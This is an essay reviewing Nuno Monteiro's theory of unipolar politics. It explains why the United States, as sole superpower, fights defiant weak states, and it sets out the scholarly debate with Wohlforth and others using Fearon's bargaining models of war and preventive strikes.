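# Why a Sole Superpower Ends Up Fighting Recalcitrant Minor Powers

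## What a sole superpower is and which strategies it can choose

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the only country able to fight sustained wars far outside its own region. Scholars of international relations call such a world unipolar, because it has one pole of power, and call the dominant state the unipole, or sole superpower. Through most of the 1990s they argued about how long this could last. In 1999 the political scientist William Wohlforth argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" that American dominance would last for decades and keep the peace. He reasoned that no state would start a contest with the United States because none could hope to win, and that weaker states would lose less by siding with Washington than by resisting.

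In *Unrest Assured*, an article published in the winter of 2011/12, the Yale political scientist Nuno Monteiro pointed out that the record was very different. The United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, fighting other states over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. All four opponents were far weaker. According to Monteiro's 2014 book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks in 1991, but American forces drove it out of Kuwait and lost only 148 troops in combat.

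Wars between a sole superpower and a minor power are hard to explain because they are so lopsided. If both sides can see who will win, the weaker one should give way and the stronger one should get what it wants without fighting. Monteiro's explanation starts from the structure of a world with one great power and depends on exact definitions.

### One great power among independent states

Monteiro defines a unipolar world as one made up of separate states, with no government above them and only one great power, which faces no competitor.

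Unipolarity differs from empire because the states remain separate. An imperial centre rules other societies and keeps them divided, whereas the other countries in a unipolar world have their own governments and the same legal standing as the strongest. Robert Jervis likewise argued in his chapter of Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity* (2012) that calling the world unipolar does not mean accusing the United States of having a worldwide empire.

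The lack of a world government, which scholars call anarchy, separates unipolarity from hegemony. Many writers call any dominant state a "hegemon", but Monteiro keeps the word for a state so strong that it controls the external behaviour of all the others, and he says his theory would not apply to a world with such a state. The United States falls well short of that control. Other states can go their own way, above all on matters they care about more than Washington does. A unipolar world is therefore, by definition, one in which at least some weak states can refuse the superpower.

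A sole superpower must be the only great power, which excludes most of the famous cases of dominance. Napoleon's France could threaten to dominate continental Europe but was no match for the British navy. From 1945 to 1949, the United States faced a Soviet army with clearly superior conventional forces across Europe and Asia. Late nineteenth-century Britain, the strongest state of its time, aimed only to keep its navy as powerful as the next two combined. By contrast, when Monteiro finished his book, the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen ocean-going war fleets combined, and the United States had accounted for almost half of the world's military spending over the previous decade. Scholars now disagree about whether the unipolar period that began in 1991 has ended. In the debate that Internationale Politik Quarterly's *The Wider View* reviews, Emma Ashford sees an "unbalanced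 multipolarity", while C. Raja Mohan holds that the United States is still the only power able to shape the international system.

### Great, major and minor powers

Monteiro sorts states by whether they can defend themselves against the world's strongest state and whether they can fight far from home. He restated his definitions in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), where he replied to three reviewers' criticisms of his book.

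A great power has robust resources of every relevant kind, a reasonable prospect of holding out against an all-out attack by the strongest state, and the capacity to sustain political and military operations in at least one important region beyond its own, on a scale similar to the strongest state's. Only the United States qualified. A major power has a reasonable prospect of holding out against such an attack but cannot match the superpower abroad. Monteiro's examples in 2011 were the other nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. A minor power can do neither, so it cannot deter the superpower from attacking it.

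Under these definitions, North Korea is a major power and Japan is a minor one, in the same class as Niue, a Pacific island state whose economy is about a million times smaller. Jeffrey Taliaferro, one of the reviewers, objected that nuclear weapons seem to be all that separates the two classes. He doubted that Germany and Japan belong among the minor powers, given their large economies and sizable conventional forces. He added that Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, was arguably better able to project influence in its region than North Korea was in East Asia.

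Monteiro's scheme marks which states the superpower could defeat on their own territory if it chose to, though it would be absurd as a ranking of importance. A crude nuclear arsenal protects a state from such a defeat better than a rich economy does. A minor power can therefore leave its class by building a bomb, which gives the superpower a reason to stop it.

Monteiro calls a minor power recalcitrant when it refuses to accept the superpower's preferences. Whether a state is minor depends on what it could do in a war with the United States, not on its policy. Most minor powers comply, and some, such as Japan, are US allies.

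Christopher Layne, another reviewer, disputed Monteiro's definition of a great power. He thinks a state needs only the ability to defend itself, which would make China a great power already and the world no longer unipolar. Monteiro answered that definitions are neither right nor wrong, only more or less useful, and pointed out that American leaders did not need to worry about Beijing's reaction when they decided to invade Afghanistan or Iraq, because China could not sustain military operations beyond East Asia. Monteiro's definition is more useful for explaining wars against weak states, since what matters to a threatened weak state is whether anyone can come to its aid. But his answer depends on the limited reach of China's forces, which could change.

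### Which wars remain possible

States can be great, major or minor powers, which makes six possible pairings of enemies. A sole superpower has no other great power to fight. Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that war between the superpower and a major power is very unlikely, and in the book he attributes this mainly to nuclear weapons. The four remaining pairings are the superpower and a minor power, two major powers, a major and a minor power, and two minor powers.

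Wohlforth had conceded that his argument applied with less force to quarrels among regional powers, or between a middling state and a small one without close ties to Washington. Monteiro disagrees with him mainly about the other two pairings. Wohlforth expected no wars between the superpower and minor powers, because minor powers would lose too much by resisting. Monteiro replies that some have more to lose than others by resisting rather than complying, so some will resist. Wohlforth also expected the United States to stay engaged abroad and to keep major powers from fighting one another. Monteiro accepts that it could, but sees no reason to assume it always will.

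### Three military strategies

The superpower can choose whether to stay engaged. In *The Scope of Unipolar Strategic Choice*, the third chapter of his book, Monteiro (2014) notes that "unipolar" describes how power is distributed, not what the strongest state does with it. That state has unusual freedom to decide because it has no equal to hold it back.

He classifies the military options by their effect on the status quo, which he defines as the existing borders, international alignments and distribution of power.

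- **Defensive dominance** tries to keep all three parts as they are.
- **Offensive dominance** tries to change at least one of them in the superpower's favour.
- **Disengagement** leaves the status quo to look after itself, so that other states may change it in their own favour.

Defence and offence differ in their aim, and a superpower on the defensive may still fight a lot. In the 2011 article, Monteiro also places six positions from the American policy debate on this scale. He counts only isolationism as disengagement. He classes offshore balancing (staying out of other regions unless a rival threatens to emerge there), selective engagement and collective security as defensive dominance. He classes primacy (the regular use of force to advance the superpower's interests) and global empire as offensive dominance.

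The superpower can follow different strategies in different regions. Monteiro wrote that between 1990 and 2001 the United States practised defensive dominance everywhere except in Africa, from which it largely disengaged after leaving Somalia in 1994. From late 2001 to 2005, under the doctrine George W. Bush adopted after the 11 September attacks, it turned to offensive dominance in the Middle East and overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. It continued defensive dominance in Europe and East Asia and remained largely disengaged from Africa.

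The classification of cases under these strategies has changed. By Taliaferro's account, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* assigns the United States offensive dominance in Europe from 1991 to 2000, where the earlier article had called the same policy defensive. Monteiro's 2013 outline of the book lists the Kosovo war as a case of defensive dominance, but Taliaferro's review of the published version lists it with Iraq as a case of offensive dominance. The later label seems better, because NATO was admitting former members of the Soviet bloc in those years, which changed international alignments in America's favour. If the theory's own author can classify one war under two strategies, any claim that a particular strategy causes more wars depends partly on how the wars are classified.

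Disengagement raises a similar difficulty. In the article, a superpower can disengage from a single region, as in Africa. Taliaferro reports that in the book, disengagement must be global and complete, and he finds it hard to imagine any American president ending every alliance and closing the network of foreign bases.

### The economic choice, and why there are six combinations

The 2014 book adds an economic decision to the superpower's choice of military strategy. The superpower can let the economies of major powers grow, even if one of them may eventually overtake its own (economic accommodation), or try to hold them back (economic containment).

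A sole superpower must choose both a military strategy and an economic one. The three military strategies are defensive dominance, offensive dominance and disengagement. Accommodation is one of two economic strategies, which concern trade and growth. Together they make six combinations. Monteiro recommends that the United States pursue "defensive accommodation", the combination of defensive dominance and economic accommodation.

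### What the choice costs

Monteiro compares the combinations by their conflict cost and competition cost. The conflict cost is what the superpower loses in wars under a given strategy, and it depends on military technology. The competition cost is what the superpower loses by provoking major powers to build up their forces until it no longer stands alone. This cost is higher the more the superpower gains from standing alone. The table shows what he expects from each combination.

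| Military strategy | Wars to expect | Competition cost if it accommodates rivals' growth | Competition cost if it contains rivals' growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Superpower against recalcitrant minor powers | None | Yes |
| Offensive dominance | The same, more often | Yes, in regions with rising major powers | Yes |
| Disengagement | Among other states, possibly including major powers | Yes | Yes |

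Monteiro (2014) points out in chapter 6, *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, that only defensive accommodation avoids the competition cost. A nuclear-armed state's survival is already secure, so it has little need to match American forces around the world unless the United States threatens its growth or upsets its region. In the preceding chapter, *Competition in the Post–Cold War Era*, he therefore expects no further military build-up against the United States from major powers as long as it keeps to defensive accommodation.

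In its simplest form, the superpower's choice is between defensive accommodation, which preserves its position as the only superpower but brings wars, and disengagement, which avoids most of those wars but eventually gives up that position. Defensive accommodation is the better choice if the benefits of remaining the sole superpower outweigh the burden of the wars. Monteiro judges that this holds for the United States, whose wars against weak states are a small burden compared with the benefits of its position.

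In the 2013 outline, the superpower either disengages or tries to change the status quo further in its own favour when the costs of war exceed the benefits. Disengagement follows directly from this comparison. Monteiro expects the second option, offensive dominance, to bring even more wars than defensive dominance, so it would make sense only if the superpower hoped to raise *B* by enough to outweigh their costs.

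Monteiro is more cautious about predicting what a superpower will actually do. In the article, he argues that a new one will probably begin with some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances from the previous era and the lack of opposition tempts it to remake the world. Later, its wars may exhaust it or lose public support, and it may withdraw. The distribution of power compels neither course. Taliaferro considers this a gap in the theory, which has no mechanism to explain why the United States moved from defence to offence in the Middle East after 2000, even though Iraq's weapons programmes had shrunk since 1991. He says that explaining the shift requires looking inside governments. Monteiro had granted much of this in 2011, when he wrote that his theory could not predict which states would go to war and that a full explanation of any one war would have to include the decisions of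 the governments involved.

He thinks defensive accommodation is the only strategy that can preserve American military dominance for decades, and that the United States should adopt it while expecting to fight often against minor powers that refuse its terms.

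## Why some weak states refuse the superpower's terms

Monteiro's forecast of frequent wars holds only if some weak states refuse the superpower's terms despite knowing how much stronger it is. Wohlforth had given good reasons to think none would.

### The case for universal compliance

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) expected American dominance to keep the peace and thought the main threat to that peace was that the United States might stop involving itself abroad.

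A state balances when it arms itself or finds allies against a stronger state, and it bandwagons when it takes the stronger state's side. Wohlforth argues that balancing could work in earlier eras because the strongest state had roughly equal rivals. With no such rival left, he writes in a passage Monteiro quotes, weaker states will bandwagon as long as they expect to lose too much by balancing. He also expects the power gap to calm quarrels between other states, since there is little doubt that the side the superpower backs will win.

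Few scholars contested this part of the argument. Most who predicted conflict expected it to come from the return of rival great powers. Monteiro wrote in 2014 that scholars still assumed unipolarity was peaceful and argued only about how long it would last.

In his review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) recalled that he had promised only the absence of rivalry for world leadership and of balancing among the major powers, not an end to all war. That promise allows for a handful of defiant weak states. But if resisting always leaves a weak state worse off than complying, then defying the superpower is always a miscalculation, and Monteiro thinks that this is wrong in some cases.

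### Comparing two costs

Monteiro agrees that a state can expect heavy losses if it resists a sole superpower, but the state weighs those losses against what it would lose by complying, and that varies greatly from state to state.

A state that accepts the superpower's terms gives up some control over its foreign policy. This matters little to a nuclear-armed state, because its survival is safe whatever the superpower does later, and it gains a lot from taking part in the existing order. A minor power takes a greater risk by complying, because it could not defend itself if the superpower later turned against it. Most minor powers comply anyway, since they judge a confrontation to be worse.

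Suppose that two weak states would both suffer a crushing defeat in a war with the superpower. One has settled borders and friendly neighbours, while the other has lost a province to a neighbour that the superpower protects. The first state loses almost nothing by complying with the superpower's terms, but the second may have to give up the province for good. The same prospect of defeat can therefore deter the first state but not the second. Wohlforth's conclusion holds only if resistance is the worse choice for every weak state, whereas Monteiro's requires just a few exceptions.

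### Why a sole superpower is hard to predict

No state can be certain what another intends, and Monteiro argues that this uncertainty grows when one state is dominant. A great power with rivals must consider how they will respond, which makes some of its choices predictable, whereas a sole superpower's policy depends much more on who governs it and what they want. He cites the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz's observation that even when a dominant power acts with restraint, "weaker states will worry about its future behavior".

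Even if a superpower's government sincerely wants to preserve the status quo, it cannot prove what its successors will do. Weak states have to consider that the superpower may turn to offensive dominance, or that it may withdraw and leave them alone with stronger neighbours.

American policy after September 2001 partly supports this fear. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro also asked why the United States attacked Iraq and not Iran, which had an active nuclear programme. Monteiro replied that the 11 September attacks had made Washington less willing to tolerate doubt about whether Iraq was building a bomb. If he is right, the danger to Iraq rose sharply because of attacks that Iraq had not carried out and that its leaders could hardly have foreseen.

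Michael Beckley, another reviewer in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of rivals. During the Cold War, defiance by even a small country could damage a superpower's prestige in front of its opponent. A sole superpower has much less reason to care about small countries, so Beckley thinks its promise to leave them alone may be believable. His argument is persuasive for a weak state that has no quarrel with the superpower or its allies, but less so for one that threatens an ally or seeks nuclear weapons, since the superpower does care about those things and has no rival to restrain it.

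### The loss of sponsors

A weak state that fears one great power has traditionally protected itself by allying with another. In Monteiro's account, such alliances turned small disputes into confrontations between great powers. When a great power threatened a weak state, the weak state's sponsor responded. A quarrel between two weak states could also draw in two great powers if each side had a sponsor.

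When Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, Moscow threatened to retaliate. Monteiro, replying to reviewers in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, says that Washington urged its allies to pull back because it knew the Soviets might act and might gain new allies among Israel's enemies. The Soviet threat was not the only reason for the American pressure, but it helped Egypt, a weak state that had no alliance treaty with Moscow. This suggests that even a possible sponsor can make an attacker's friends hesitate.

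When the only great power threatens a weak state, no other great power exists to protect that state. Weak states also lose a source of restraint, because great powers used to discipline the smaller states that depended on them. The superpower also no longer has to fear that a war against a weak state will grow into a war against an equal.

Monteiro does not think major powers can protect weak states from the superpower. Major powers' own survival is secure, so they have little reason to defy the superpower for another state, and their forces can do little far from home. Serbia counted on Russia, its traditional ally, during the Kosovo war of 1999. Russian support weakened as the bombing went on, and by mid-May Russia was pressing Serbia to accept a settlement that Russia had agreed with the Group of Seven large industrial democracies. Monteiro's argument would be weaker if Russia or China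 became willing and able to fight for a distant partner.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Monteiro reports, Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq no longer had a patron. If it had still had the Soviets, he said, "none of this would have happened". The Soviet Union still existed at the time but was pulling back from its commitments abroad. Monteiro takes the remark as evidence that the lack of a sponsor made the war possible. Some caution is warranted because the remark is a defeated government's explanation of its own defeat. Aziz may have meant that Moscow would have deterred the American attack, or that it would have stopped Iraq from invading Kuwait.

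The remark also partly fits Wohlforth's theory, because losing a sponsor makes resistance more dangerous, which should make weak states more careful. Monteiro's explanation requires that the loss also make compliance less attractive. It plausibly does, because a state that complies and is later threatened has nobody else to turn to. Neither Monteiro nor his critics have measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs from state to state.

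Critics also doubt that sponsors were ever so reliable. Wohlforth points out that dependable guarantees are hard to find in any international system, and that alliances sometimes spread or prolong wars. Many scholars think the Cold War rivalry made regional conflicts much deadlier. Wohlforth suggests comparing cases from different systems that are otherwise as similar as possible, since it is difficult to know how much the loss of alliances matters without such comparisons. Beckley adds, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, that only some minor powers received guarantees during the Cold War. Most of those that received them still developed nuclear weapons or considered doing so, because they feared their protector would abandon them.

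Monteiro had acknowledged in the article that guarantees often prove unreliable. He replied to Beckley that the problem exists in every system but is worse in a unipolar one, where a recalcitrant minor power cannot find a great-power sponsor. The lack of a sponsor makes nuclear weapons more valuable to the weak state and war less risky for the superpower. I find no comparison in this debate that settles how much worse the problem is in a unipolar system.

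### The four conditions of extreme self-help

Monteiro calls the position of a recalcitrant minor power in a unipolar world "extreme self-help." He defines it by four conditions, most of which are also found in other international systems.

| Condition | Which states face it |
|---|---|
| There is no government above states (anarchy) | All states, in every system |
| A state cannot be sure what others intend | All states, in every system |
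| Its forces are too weak to deter a great power | Minor powers, in every system |
| No great power is available as a sponsor | Recalcitrant minor powers in a unipolar world |

Of the reasons a weak state might refuse the superpower's terms, only the lack of any possible sponsor is unique to unipolarity, though this lack also makes uncertainty about the superpower's intentions harder to live with. Without a sponsor, a state that has defied the superpower depends on the superpower's goodwill. It will therefore try to strengthen its conventional forces, find ways of fighting that offset the superpower's advantages and, most likely, acquire nuclear weapons. The superpower has reasons to prevent this, and the disagreement can lead to war.

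Monteiro reserves the term "extreme self-help" for states that refuse the superpower's terms. A minor power that complies could not deter the superpower either, but it can often rely on the superpower's protection, as Japan does. On this reading, a state enters extreme self-help by refusing, so being in that position can explain what the state does next but not why it refused.

### Which states refuse

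Monteiro attributes these refusals mainly to regional politics. To dominate a region, a superpower needs allies or informal partners there, which usually have old conflicts with some of their neighbours. When the superpower protects one side, the other side finds it harder to improve its security or build ties within the region. The old grievances may be no worse than before, but the unprotected side can now expect less from the existing order.

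A state that finds the status quo unacceptable has less to lose from a failed challenge than a contented one, so it may prefer a small chance of improvement to the certainty of no change. Monteiro cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in 1973. In both cases the attackers knew they were considerably weaker than their targets, but they attacked because they found the prewar situation unacceptable.

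These examples support the general point about risk, but they fit the theory poorly. Neither comes from a unipolar world. Monteiro's list of great powers includes Japan from 1895 to 1945, so Japan was not a minor power when it attacked. Egypt and Syria attacked a regional rival, and they had Soviet weapons and backing. None of the three was in extreme self-help. All three also started wars, whereas a recalcitrant state may only reject a demand or continue a weapons programme.

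Iraq in 1990 looks like a better match, since it was a minor power that invaded a neighbour just as the Soviet Union was retreating. But Monteiro says Saddam Hussein was convinced the United States would not oppose the invasion. If so, the problem was uncertainty: he misjudged what the superpower would allow, and did not knowingly accept a war against a much stronger enemy because he found peace intolerable.

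Weak states may also refuse for reasons that do not depend on regional rivalries. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro accepts political scientist Todd Sechser's argument that small states may resist to earn a reputation for toughness, because they fear that one concession will bring further demands. He also thinks that regimes whose ideology clashes with the superpower's are more likely to refuse, but he leaves ideology out of his theory because it does not follow from the distribution of power.

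### Why so few resist

In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Taliaferro mainly asks why so few states are recalcitrant. If every state without a nuclear deterrent is in extreme self-help, they should all feel the same pressure, yet most are obedient. The only difference he can see is that recalcitrant states will take great risks to improve their position, and he asks what makes the others so cautious.

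Wohlforth's prediction is correct for nearly all weak states. More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Across the article and the roundtable, Monteiro gives about half a dozen examples of minor powers that defied the United States after the Cold War: Iran, Iraq, Libya, Serbia, Afghanistan under the Taliban, and North Korea before it built a bomb.

Part of the answer is that the superpower protects many of the states that comply and has no quarrel with most of the rest of them. But this doesn't explain why some states seek that arrangement and others reject it. Monteiro agreed with Taliaferro that he had no fully developed account of which minor powers become recalcitrant. He pointed again to ideology and to states on the wrong side of a local rivalry. He had kept the theory simple on purpose because he thinks a simple theory is easier to prove wrong, and he invited others to add what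 he had left out.

Local rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. Egypt and Syria were both rivals of Israel, an American ally, and both found the status quo unacceptable in 1973. Egypt became an American partner after it signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979 and got back the territory it wanted, the Sinai peninsula, although Washington went on protecting Israel. Syria did not recover the Golan Heights, which Israel had also captured in 1967, and remained hostile. This supports Monteiro's idea that the value of the status quo matters, and it suggests that a superpower can sometimes gain a state's compliance by giving it what it wants. However, Egypt could offer to leave the Soviet camp, an advantage that today's recalcitrant states lack.

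How much a weak state values the status quo is also hard to observe directly. If the only evidence that a government finds the existing order intolerable is that it defies the superpower, the explanation is circular. A researcher could build an independent measure from lost territory, exclusion from trade or the threat of a hostile neighbour, then check whether states that score badly refuse more often. Monteiro does not offer such a test.

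Afghanistan fits Monteiro's theory least well. Wohlforth finds it hard to connect its logic to the behaviour of the Taliban government, al-Qaeda and the Bush White House around 2001. The Taliban were sheltering al-Qaeda, which had attacked the United States, and their refusal to give up its leader had little to do with regional borders or a neighbouring American ally. Monteiro replied to Taliaferro that his theory covers terrorist groups only when they capture a state, which al-Qaeda had not done. The Taliban had captured one, but the theory would not have identified them as likely to refuse.

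## Why refusal can end in war instead of a bargain

A weak state that refuses the superpower's terms might still avoid war by reaching a different settlement, for example by giving up a weapons programme in exchange for an end to sanctions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that know what they would lose in a war so often fail to reach such a settlement. Monteiro and his critics both work from Fearon's answer.

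Fearon thought that several familiar explanations of war were incomplete. Without a world government, nothing prevents a state from attacking, but that does not explain why a state would choose such a wasteful way of getting what it wants. Expected gains do not explain war either, because even if each side expects to gain more than it loses, both would do better still by agreeing on the likely result in advance and not fighting. A weak state's anger at the status quo explains why its government wants change, but that government should still prefer a modest negotiated change to a war it will almost certainly lose.

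### Why a better deal almost always exists

Fearon illustrates the point with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The same arithmetic applies to a superpower and a weak state. Let the matter in dispute be worth 1, and let *p* be the superpower's chance of winning a war. Let *c(s)* and *c(w)* be the costs of war to the strong and weak sides, as shares of what is in dispute. War is then worth *p* − *c(s)* to the superpower and 1 − *p* − *c(w)* to the weak state. Both sides do better with any settlement that gives the superpower more than *p* − *c(s)* and less than *p* + *c(w)* than they do with war. The distance between these limits is the sum of the two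 costs, so there is some room for a deal as long as war costs anything.

A very high *p* shifts this range towards the superpower without narrowing it. This is Wohlforth's case for expecting universal compliance, put in bargaining terms.

The costs are shares of the stake, so they depend on how much each side cares about it. A superpower with little interest in a dispute has a high *c(s)* even if it would lose few soldiers.

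Fearon assumes that leaders do not like to gamble with their state's survival and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. Monteiro's account of dissatisfied states fits poorly with the first assumption. Fearon doubts that many leaders have liked such gambles, though he allows that Hitler may have.

Fearon also doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since governments can add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. Two states that cannot split a prize could draw lots for it, with odds matching their chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result. Powell therefore counts such cases as commitment problems, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon's other main explanation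 for war is that each side knows things the other does not.

### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

A government knows more than its opponent does about its own forces, its plans and how much it is prepared to suffer. If both sides shared what they knew, they could find the range of acceptable deals. But each wants a good deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or determination, and the other side knows this.

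In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little in Berlin. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by announcing how good its army was, because they would not have believed it, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan.

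Bluffers can make threats too, so a government that wants to be believed has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. Fearon points out that these actions can themselves raise the risk of war. He adds that wanting a reputation for toughness can lead a small state or group into a war it expects to lose, and gives Finland and the Chechens as examples.

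When a superpower confronts a minor power, there is little doubt about who would win the main battles, so the uncertainty is mostly about the losses each side will suffer. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, write that Saddam Hussein hoped that Russia or France would block an invasion in 2003 and that, if neither did, he could kill enough American soldiers to turn public opinion against the war. He was badly wrong, but he had no direct way to learn how many casualties Washington would accept.

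### Promises without an enforcer

Hidden information can cause a war by leading one side to guess wrong, but commitment problems can cause one even when both sides agree about everything, including who would win.

Suppose a weak state can build a weapon that would greatly improve its position. The superpower would be willing to leave the state alone if it stayed unarmed, and both sides would prefer that arrangement to war. But once the pressure eases, the weak state can get a better deal by arming after all, and no court or police force can make it keep its promise.

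The superpower's promise has the same defect. If the weak state dismantles its programme, it gives up what made the superpower willing to bargain. The superpower can then raise its demands or attack with less to lose than before.

Fearon notices a partial way out of the first problem. A state that is about to become stronger may want to give up some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. A weak state could, for instance, destroy its enrichment plants while foreign inspectors watch. This makes its own promise more believable but leaves it more exposed if the superpower breaks its promise. Fearon describes a related problem in which a state that gives up strategically important territory is weaker in the next round of bargaining. Giving up a weapons programme has a similar effect, so a recalcitrant minor power may reject terms that look generous.

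The commitment problem would exist even if each government knew the other's motives. Monteiro points out that nobody can predict a sole superpower's intentions, which gives the weak state a further reason for distrust.

### When attacking early pays

A war that a state starts to stop an adversary from becoming stronger is a preventive war, and a short calculation shows when the superpower gains from one. Let its chance of winning be *p* now and *q* after the weak state has armed. If it attacks now, it expects *p* − *c(s)*. If it waits, the weak state arms, and the two then bargain in the new situation. Assume that the superpower makes the final offer. It will give the weak state just enough to make war unattractive, and keep *q* + *c(w)* for itself. Attacking now is better for the superpower when *p* − *c(s)* is greater than *q* + *c(w)*, or:

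*p* − *q* > *c(s)* + *c(w)*

The left side is the loss of power the superpower expects, and the right side is the total cost of the war to both states. The figures in the table are invented. In both rows, the superpower's chance of winning falls from 0.95 to 0.40 once the weak state is armed, and war costs the weak state 0.30.

| Cost of war to the superpower | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Loss of power | Total cost of war | Better choice |
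|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Attack |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Wait |

In the first row, both sides would prefer a permanent settlement to war if the weak state stayed unarmed and kept, say, 0.05 of the stake. War leaves the superpower with 0.90 instead of 0.95, and the weak state with −0.25, which is less than it would get by conceding everything. They fight because the weak state cannot credibly promise to stay unarmed.

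The calculation assumes that the weak state will certainly arm if the superpower waits, that arming costs the weak state nothing, that a war ends its programme for good, and that both sides know all the numbers. It also leaves out anything the superpower could obtain while waiting.

The assumption about who makes the later offer matters most. If the armed weak state could dictate terms, the superpower would get only *q* − *c(s)*. The superpower would then lose *c(s)* whether it fought now or bargained later, so it would do better by attacking whenever *p* is greater than *q*. In intermediate cases, where the superpower keeps a share *b* of what the two sides save by not fighting, it does better by attacking when *p* − *q* is greater than *b* times their total cost of war. In the second row of the table, the superpower would hold back only if it expected to keep more than about 92 per cent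 of those savings. A government that expects an armed opponent to bargain hard can therefore see even a costly war as worthwhile.

In Fearon's own version, the rising state makes a new take-it-or-leave-it demand in every period of an endless series. The declining state attacks when δ*p₂* − *p₁* is greater than *c*(1 − δ)². Here δ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that measures how much governments care about the future, *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war as a multiple of one period's stake. With the same odds and a δ of 0.9, the left side is 0.49, while the right side is only 0.03 even for a war that costs as much as three periods of holding the entire stake. Patient governments may therefore accept very costly wars to avoid a lasting loss of power.

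In this account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though its rival might never attack it. Fearon gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

### Arming in secret

Fearon treats the change in power as something that simply happens, as when one economy grows faster than another. Weak states that worry a superpower mostly become stronger because they decide to, by building weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, put that decision into the model. (Alexandre Debs was Monteiro's colleague at Yale.) Their game runs in this order:

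1. The weak state decides whether to invest in new weapons, which it must pay for now but can use only later.
2. The superpower receives information about that decision, which may fail to reveal a programme that exists.
3. The superpower either attacks or offers a settlement.
4. If there is no war, any weapons become usable, and later bargaining reflects the new balance of power.

The delay between paying for the weapons and using them gives the superpower time to start a preventive war. Whether it does depends on what it can see.

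Debs and Monteiro find that if the superpower can see everything the weak state does, peace always prevails, however large the potential change in power. In the first row of the table, the superpower would attack a state that armed openly, and the weak state knows this, so it does not arm. In the second row, an attack would leave the superpower worse off than tolerating the arming, so the weak state can arm openly without being attacked. The inequality therefore shows when a threat of preventive war is believable. When arming is visible, a believable threat normally makes the war unnecessary. The weak state's inability to commit to staying unarmed does not lead to war as long as fear of attack keeps it from arming.

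Secrecy changes this, because the weak state may hope to finish a weapon before the superpower finds out. In a simplified version of the game, the superpower cannot see whether the weak state is arming. The numbers are those in the first row, and a secret programme lowers the weak state's payoff by 0.10. If the superpower leaves an unarmed state alone, it can get its way completely, for a payoff of 1. If it leaves an arming state alone, it gets 0.70. Attacking gives it 0.90 in either case.

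No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the superpower never attacked, the weak state would arm and gain 0.20. If the superpower always attacked, arming would waste money, so the weak state would not arm, and the superpower would then have no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, both sides act unpredictably, with the weak state arming one time in three and the superpower attacking two times in three. Because the superpower attacks without knowing whether the weak state is arming, two-thirds of its wars are against a state that is not. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken" because the superpower chose them deliberately but picked the wrong target.

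A lower cost of war makes this worse. If the superpower's cost fell from 0.05 to 0.02, the weak state would arm only about 23 per cent of the time, because the superpower would attack on slighter suspicion. But about 77 per cent of the wars would then be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also find in their fuller game that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. A sole superpower faces this problem because its military advantage lowers its cost of war.

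Better surveillance, by AI or other means, would make such wars less likely unless the same technology also made them cheaper. If the superpower detected one secret programme in five, its chance of attacking without evidence would fall from 67 to about 47 per cent. Above a detection rate of about 36 per cent, the weak state would stop arming and the superpower could safely leave it alone.

The probabilities are best read as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, not as governments choosing war at random. They also limit what the theory can explain. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Debs and Monteiro likewise say that their theory shows when war becomes more likely but does not predict particular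 wars.

### Paying a weak state not to arm

Besides attacking or waiting, the superpower could bargain over the weapons programme itself. William Spaniel criticised Debs and Monteiro in 2013 for giving this option too little attention. The superpower could offer the weak state what it would receive after arming, minus the cost of arming. The weak state would then gain nothing by building the weapon, so its promise not to build would be believable even if nobody could observe whether it was building.

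In the example, an armed weak state receives 0.30 of the stake. If a programme costs 0.10, the superpower would have to offer 0.20 and keep 0.80, so it would rather fight and get 0.90. If the programme costs between 0.20 and 0.30, the necessary offer is small enough that the superpower prefers it to war. Above 0.30, arming is not worthwhile, and the weak state gets nothing.

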